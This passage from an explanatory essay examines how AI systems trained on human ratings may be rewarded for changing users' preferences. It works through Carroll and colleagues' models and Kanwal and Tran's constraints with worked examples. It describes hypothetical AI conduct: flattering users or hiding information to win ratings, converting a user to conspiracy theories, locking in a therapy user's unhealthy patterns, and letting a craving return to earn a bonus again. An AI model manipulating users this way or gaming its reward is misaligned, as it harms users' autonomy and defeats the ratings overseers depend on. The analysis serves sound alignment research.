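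| Whose preferences score each day | Formula | Leave him alone | Show him theories every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bob of the first morning | Σ *R*<sub>θ₀</sub> | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is that day | Σ *R*<sub>θₜ</sub> | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| The Bob who exists at the end | Σ *R*<sub>θ_H</sub> | 30 | 300 |

Scoring an AI by the preferences Bob ends up with lets it produce whichever Bob is easiest to please. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings works roughly this way, because people rate a response after reading it. A response that flatters them or hides information can therefore earn a better rating.

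Scoring each day by the preferences Bob has that day seems fairer, but it still favours converting him if the period is longer than two days. Carroll and colleagues compare this method to recommenders that maximize clicks over time. Over two days, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. From the third day on, the converted Bob's enthusiasm outweighs the original Bob's horror. They prove a general version for a simple deterministic case where a person has two possible reward functions and the AI can switch him irreversibly from one to the other. If the average reward after the switch can exceed the best average without it, this method favours the switch over any long enough period, because the daily gains eventually exceed the one-time loss from switching.

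Even if Bob minded his conversion more and rated it −1,000 instead of −100, it would still become worthwhile from the thirteenth day instead of the third. To be safe, he would have to make the penalty larger as the period got longer. But if the original Bob may choose his numbers strategically, so may the conspiracy theorist, and as Carroll and colleagues observe, the two would keep choosing more extreme numbers to outweigh each other, without end.

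Scoring by Bob's initial preferences avoids all this, and an AI that did so would leave him alone. But this works only because he starts with the right outlook. If the AI first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, it will show him theories every day, and if he happens to recover, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences from time to time may not free him, because after the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may say he wants to remain one.

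Their less exotic example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the system learns his preferences, it will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Initial scoring can also lead an AI to change the preferences it serves. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant can motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step of it −10, but the assistant still follows his original preferences, so it keeps him writing poetry. A recorded veto has the same flaw if it records what Derek wants from life but not how he would feel about an assistant that held him to it.

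Designers could also score events by the preferences Bob would have had without any AI. This allows his preferences to develop naturally, but it gives the AI no credit for helping him develop further. It can also still favour influencing him when that scores well by his natural preferences, as it does by Derek's. Another option is to forbid the AI to change how his preferences would have developed. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the AI can follow this rule only by doing nothing.

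### A veto for every possible Bob

Since no single Bob seems fit to do the scoring, Carroll and colleagues try asking all of them. They call a policy π "unambiguously desirable" if

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ in Θ,

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward by the standards of a person in state θ, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. No version of the person may judge the AI to be worse than no AI. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

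They note that this test generalizes Pettigrew's proposal to ask people both before and after a nudge. Unlike his weighted averages, it doesn't let a future self's contentment outweigh the present self's objection, so Nora's assistant can't pass just by making her happy in the choir.

The rule protects Bob completely. Each day of conspiracy theories is 110 points worse for the original Bob than being left alone, so he blocks them all, and the AI does nothing. The AI can't get around his veto by converting him first, because Θ contains every version of Bob that some policy could produce, whether or not it ever does. The original Bob's veto therefore still applies after Bob has changed.

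But this also gives a veto to versions of Bob who will never exist. Suppose the AI could offer him a short course on checking sources. Bob would like it, but the conspiracy theorist the AI could turn him into would hate it. That objection rules out the course, even though Bob will become a conspiracy theorist only if the AI makes him one. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the more hypothetical people can object, and the less it can do for anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may be the only policy that passes in many settings, and suggest that we should then perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

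Even inaction can be hard to identify, because a recommender has to show users something. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect that a system based on users' votes would show it by default, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

In their most instructive example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once energized, she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Any rule based only on those numbers must therefore treat the personal trainer and the conspiracy theories alike, and many of us would allow the trainer to nudge her.

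The two cases may differ in what each person thinks of the change beforehand. Even while tired, Diana may wish she wanted to exercise, whereas Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. The model can't represent this difference directly, because people in it evaluate the AI's actions but can't separately evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, and think that adding such meta-preferences might better capture personal autonomy and the legitimacy of influence. They note in an appendix footnote that this may be easy to do if the state of the world contains enough information to recover θ.

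Suppose tired Diana gives a bonus of 120 to becoming energized. By her standards, the first nudge now scores −100 + 120 = 20, compared with 10 for being left alone. If the AI nudges her on the first of three days and then does nothing, she scores the result at 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, compared with 30 if it does nothing throughout. Energized Diana also prefers the nudge, scoring the two options at −100 and −300 respectively. The bonus therefore makes the nudge unambiguously desirable. Bob is as safe as before because he gives no bonus to his conversion.

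However, the AI can do better by nudging Diana on the first day, letting her tire on the second and nudging her again on the third. Tired Diana scores this at 20 + 10 + 20 = 50, because the AI earns the bonus each time she recovers. Exercising every other day is fine, but if the bonus were for getting rid of a craving, the AI would have a reason to let the craving come back so that it could earn the bonus again. A limit on what the AI may do avoids this problem because the AI earns nothing by obeying it.

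### Five constraints in place of a reward

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use limits of this sort. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and have little patience with a standard that would often recommend inaction. Their AI estimates a person's well-being over a whole course of events, τ, and tries to improve it. It may consider only policies that satisfy five constraints:

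- **Inner coherence.** People have short-term wants, practical goals, commitments about who they are, and abstract values. The total conflict between these layers over time must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person as she is at the end must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must stay close enough to what they would have been under some baseline policy.
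- **Epistemic integrity.** The expected error in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences must not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it must preserve her ability to shape her own future.

Kanwal and Tran give formulas for all but the last. For reflective endorsement, the condition is

*D*<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>refl</sub>,

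where θ<sub>*T*</sub> is the person's final preference state and *D*<sub>refl</sub> is high if, from that standpoint, she would have preferred some readily available alternative to τ. The designers choose the tolerance ε<sub>refl</sub>.

For bounded influence, they measure how far the AI's policy π has taken a person from the baseline policy π₀ at time *t*:

Δ<sub>θ</sub>(*t*; π, π₀) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>]).

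Here E is the expected preference state and *d* is a measure of distance. The distances must sum to at most a budget *B*, and none may exceed δ<sub>max</sub>.

The two constraints work differently over Bob's three days. We can measure final Bob's dissatisfaction as the best score he could have had, by his own final standards, minus the score he got. We set the distance from the original Bob to the conspiracy theorist to 1 and use leaving him alone as the baseline.

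| What the AI does | Bob at the end | Final Bob's dissatisfaction | Sum of distances from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | Original | 30 − 30 = 0 | 0 |
| Shows him theories for three days | Conspiracy theorist | 300 − 300 = 0 | 3 |
| Shows him theories for two days, then stops | Original | 30 − (−190) = 220 | 2 |

Reflective endorsement doesn't distinguish a successful conversion from no conversion. It rules out only the policy that stops early enough for Bob to recover and complain. An AI that has already converted him, and has to keep his final dissatisfaction low, therefore has an incentive to continue. The constraint has the same weakness as later consent, except that it allows some dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran mention asking for endorsement over a longer period instead of at a single moment, but this would help only if the period included some time before the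 conversion.

Bounded influence stops the conversion. With a budget below 2, both policies that show Bob conspiracy theories are inadmissible, no matter how delighted he would be at the end. Final Bob's opinion doesn't enter the calculation, so the AI gains nothing by changing it. Bob needs this constraint, but it depends on several choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open.

The choice of baseline matters most. Under the proposal, the baseline may be minimal intervention in some contexts and, for an educational system, what a human tutor would do. A company could also use last year's recommender as its baseline. If that system was already feeding Bob conspiracy theories, the new one can do the same at a measured distance of zero. And if all Bob's friends are conspiracy theorists and he would have come to believe the theories anyway, the AI uses up its budget by helping him resist them.

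Choosing how to measure distance gives designers almost as much freedom. They could track a hundred of Bob's preferences, including his tastes in food and music, count his conversion as a change in two of them, and report that he is 98 per cent unchanged.

Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also fail to detect some risks of large changes. Suppose 0 represents the original Bob and 1 represents the conspiracy theorist. A policy with a one in ten chance of converting him completely then has the same expected result, 0.1, as a policy that is certain to move him a tenth of the way. Opposite changes can also cancel out. If an AI is equally likely to turn someone into a left-wing or right-wing zealot, her expected preferences may stay in the middle, where she started.

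The limit δ<sub>max</sub> also doesn't quite work as intended. Kanwal and Tran introduce it to control how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far Bob's preferences may be from the baseline on any given day, regardless of what they were the day before. It therefore catches slow drift, which is useful, but it lets an AI move his preferences the whole permitted distance overnight.

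A tight budget also blocks good edits. The unwilling addict wants to lose his craving, but any cure would take him far from where he would otherwise have been. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when a person's existing path already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. But to make an exception for the addict, the designers have to decide which paths are harmful or ask him.

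The other constraints help Bob somewhat. If the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity forbids the AI to convert him by making him believe them. It would do much less for Nora, whose assistant can steer her with true facts in a well-chosen order, or for Quentin, who already knows the facts about tap water. Inner coherence might even work against people like the surgeon torn between her ambition and her children, since the AI could satisfy it by settling a conflict she may be better off keeping.

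An empowerment constraint protects people most when the AI is unsure what they want. But an AI that makes its users more predictable has less reason to be unsure about them, so the constraint limits it less as it gets to know the people it has changed.

Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. Franklin and colleagues, however, use it for preferences that people themselves hold, such as the mushroom hater's wish to like mushrooms. Nobody asks Bob whether he wants bounded influence or inner coherence, and he may want neither. He might hope for a sudden religious conversion that would set his values against his habits for years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the constraints reflect normative choices and aren't uniquely correct. There is nothing wrong with such rules, and a ban on manipulation may well be better if users can't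 waive it. But it would then protect Bob as building regulations do, largely regardless of what he thinks of his own desires.

### What approval can and can't reveal

Evidence from a real system suggests that asking for people's approval might not catch unwanted influence. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, without any direct interaction or persuasive content. These users had no message to accept or reject. They could have said sincerely whether they approved of each post and still not noticed how the selection of posts affected them.

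They also report a randomized study from before the 2018 US elections, in which people who lost access to Facebook read less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. This suggests that someone's continued use of a platform is poor evidence that it is good for her. The study doesn't show that she would choose to leave on reflection, since she might prefer being well informed to feeling better.

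Satisfaction scores may be no more sensitive. According to Kanwal and Tran, recommender systems can make people's consumption more alike over time, and narrow what they come across and choose, without making them more satisfied overall. A company that tracked only satisfaction would not notice its users' tastes narrowing.

We can also ask people in advance what they want from an AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to an existing survey, PRISM. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI language model how to behave, and to write two to five sentences about the traits it should have and the behaviour they didn't want to see. One researcher classified all the answers by the values they mentioned, and a second independently classified a tenth of them.

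Of the respondents, 49 per cent asked for truthfulness. The most widely rejected trait was being "influential", which 265 people (18 per cent) opposed. Only 12 people wanted it, and another 5 had mixed or unclear views. Some of those opposed wanted the AI to let people make their own decisions.

The figure of 18 per cent should be read with care because the category also covers complaints about bias. A respondent who complained that AI models rely too much on Western data counts as opposing influence, as does one who complained of a "woke/liberal" slant, but such people may object mainly to the direction of the influence. The two researchers who classified the answers also agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

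On the other hand, the question didn't mention influence, so these respondents raised the subject themselves. The answers averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as people's first thoughts. More people might have objected if asked about it, but we can't tell how many. The survey also didn't ask people about their preferences over their own desires, so it doesn't measure how many would refuse a desire edit.

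An instruction given in advance can show an objection that a rating of a finished answer can easily miss. Chatbot training often relies on people choosing the better of two responses. Someone who wants to make up his own mind may still choose the more persuasive response, because it has already persuaded him by the time he compares the two. His earlier instruction at least describes what he didn't want to happen.

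People's instructions also differ too much for one set of limits to suit everyone. In the same survey, 131 people wanted the AI to seem human and 76 wanted it not to. Some asked for emotional support or a virtual friend, while a few worried that AI might replace human relationships. An AI friend will presumably influence the people who confide in it, and someone who asks for both a friend and a neutral adviser may not have noticed the conflict. Some respondents wrote conditional instructions, such as that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A system could follow such an instruction literally and still learn which conversations tend to end with the user asking it to sound human.

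Four in five respondents said nothing about influence either way. A rule that lets an AI edit the desires of anyone who doesn't object would therefore let it edit theirs.
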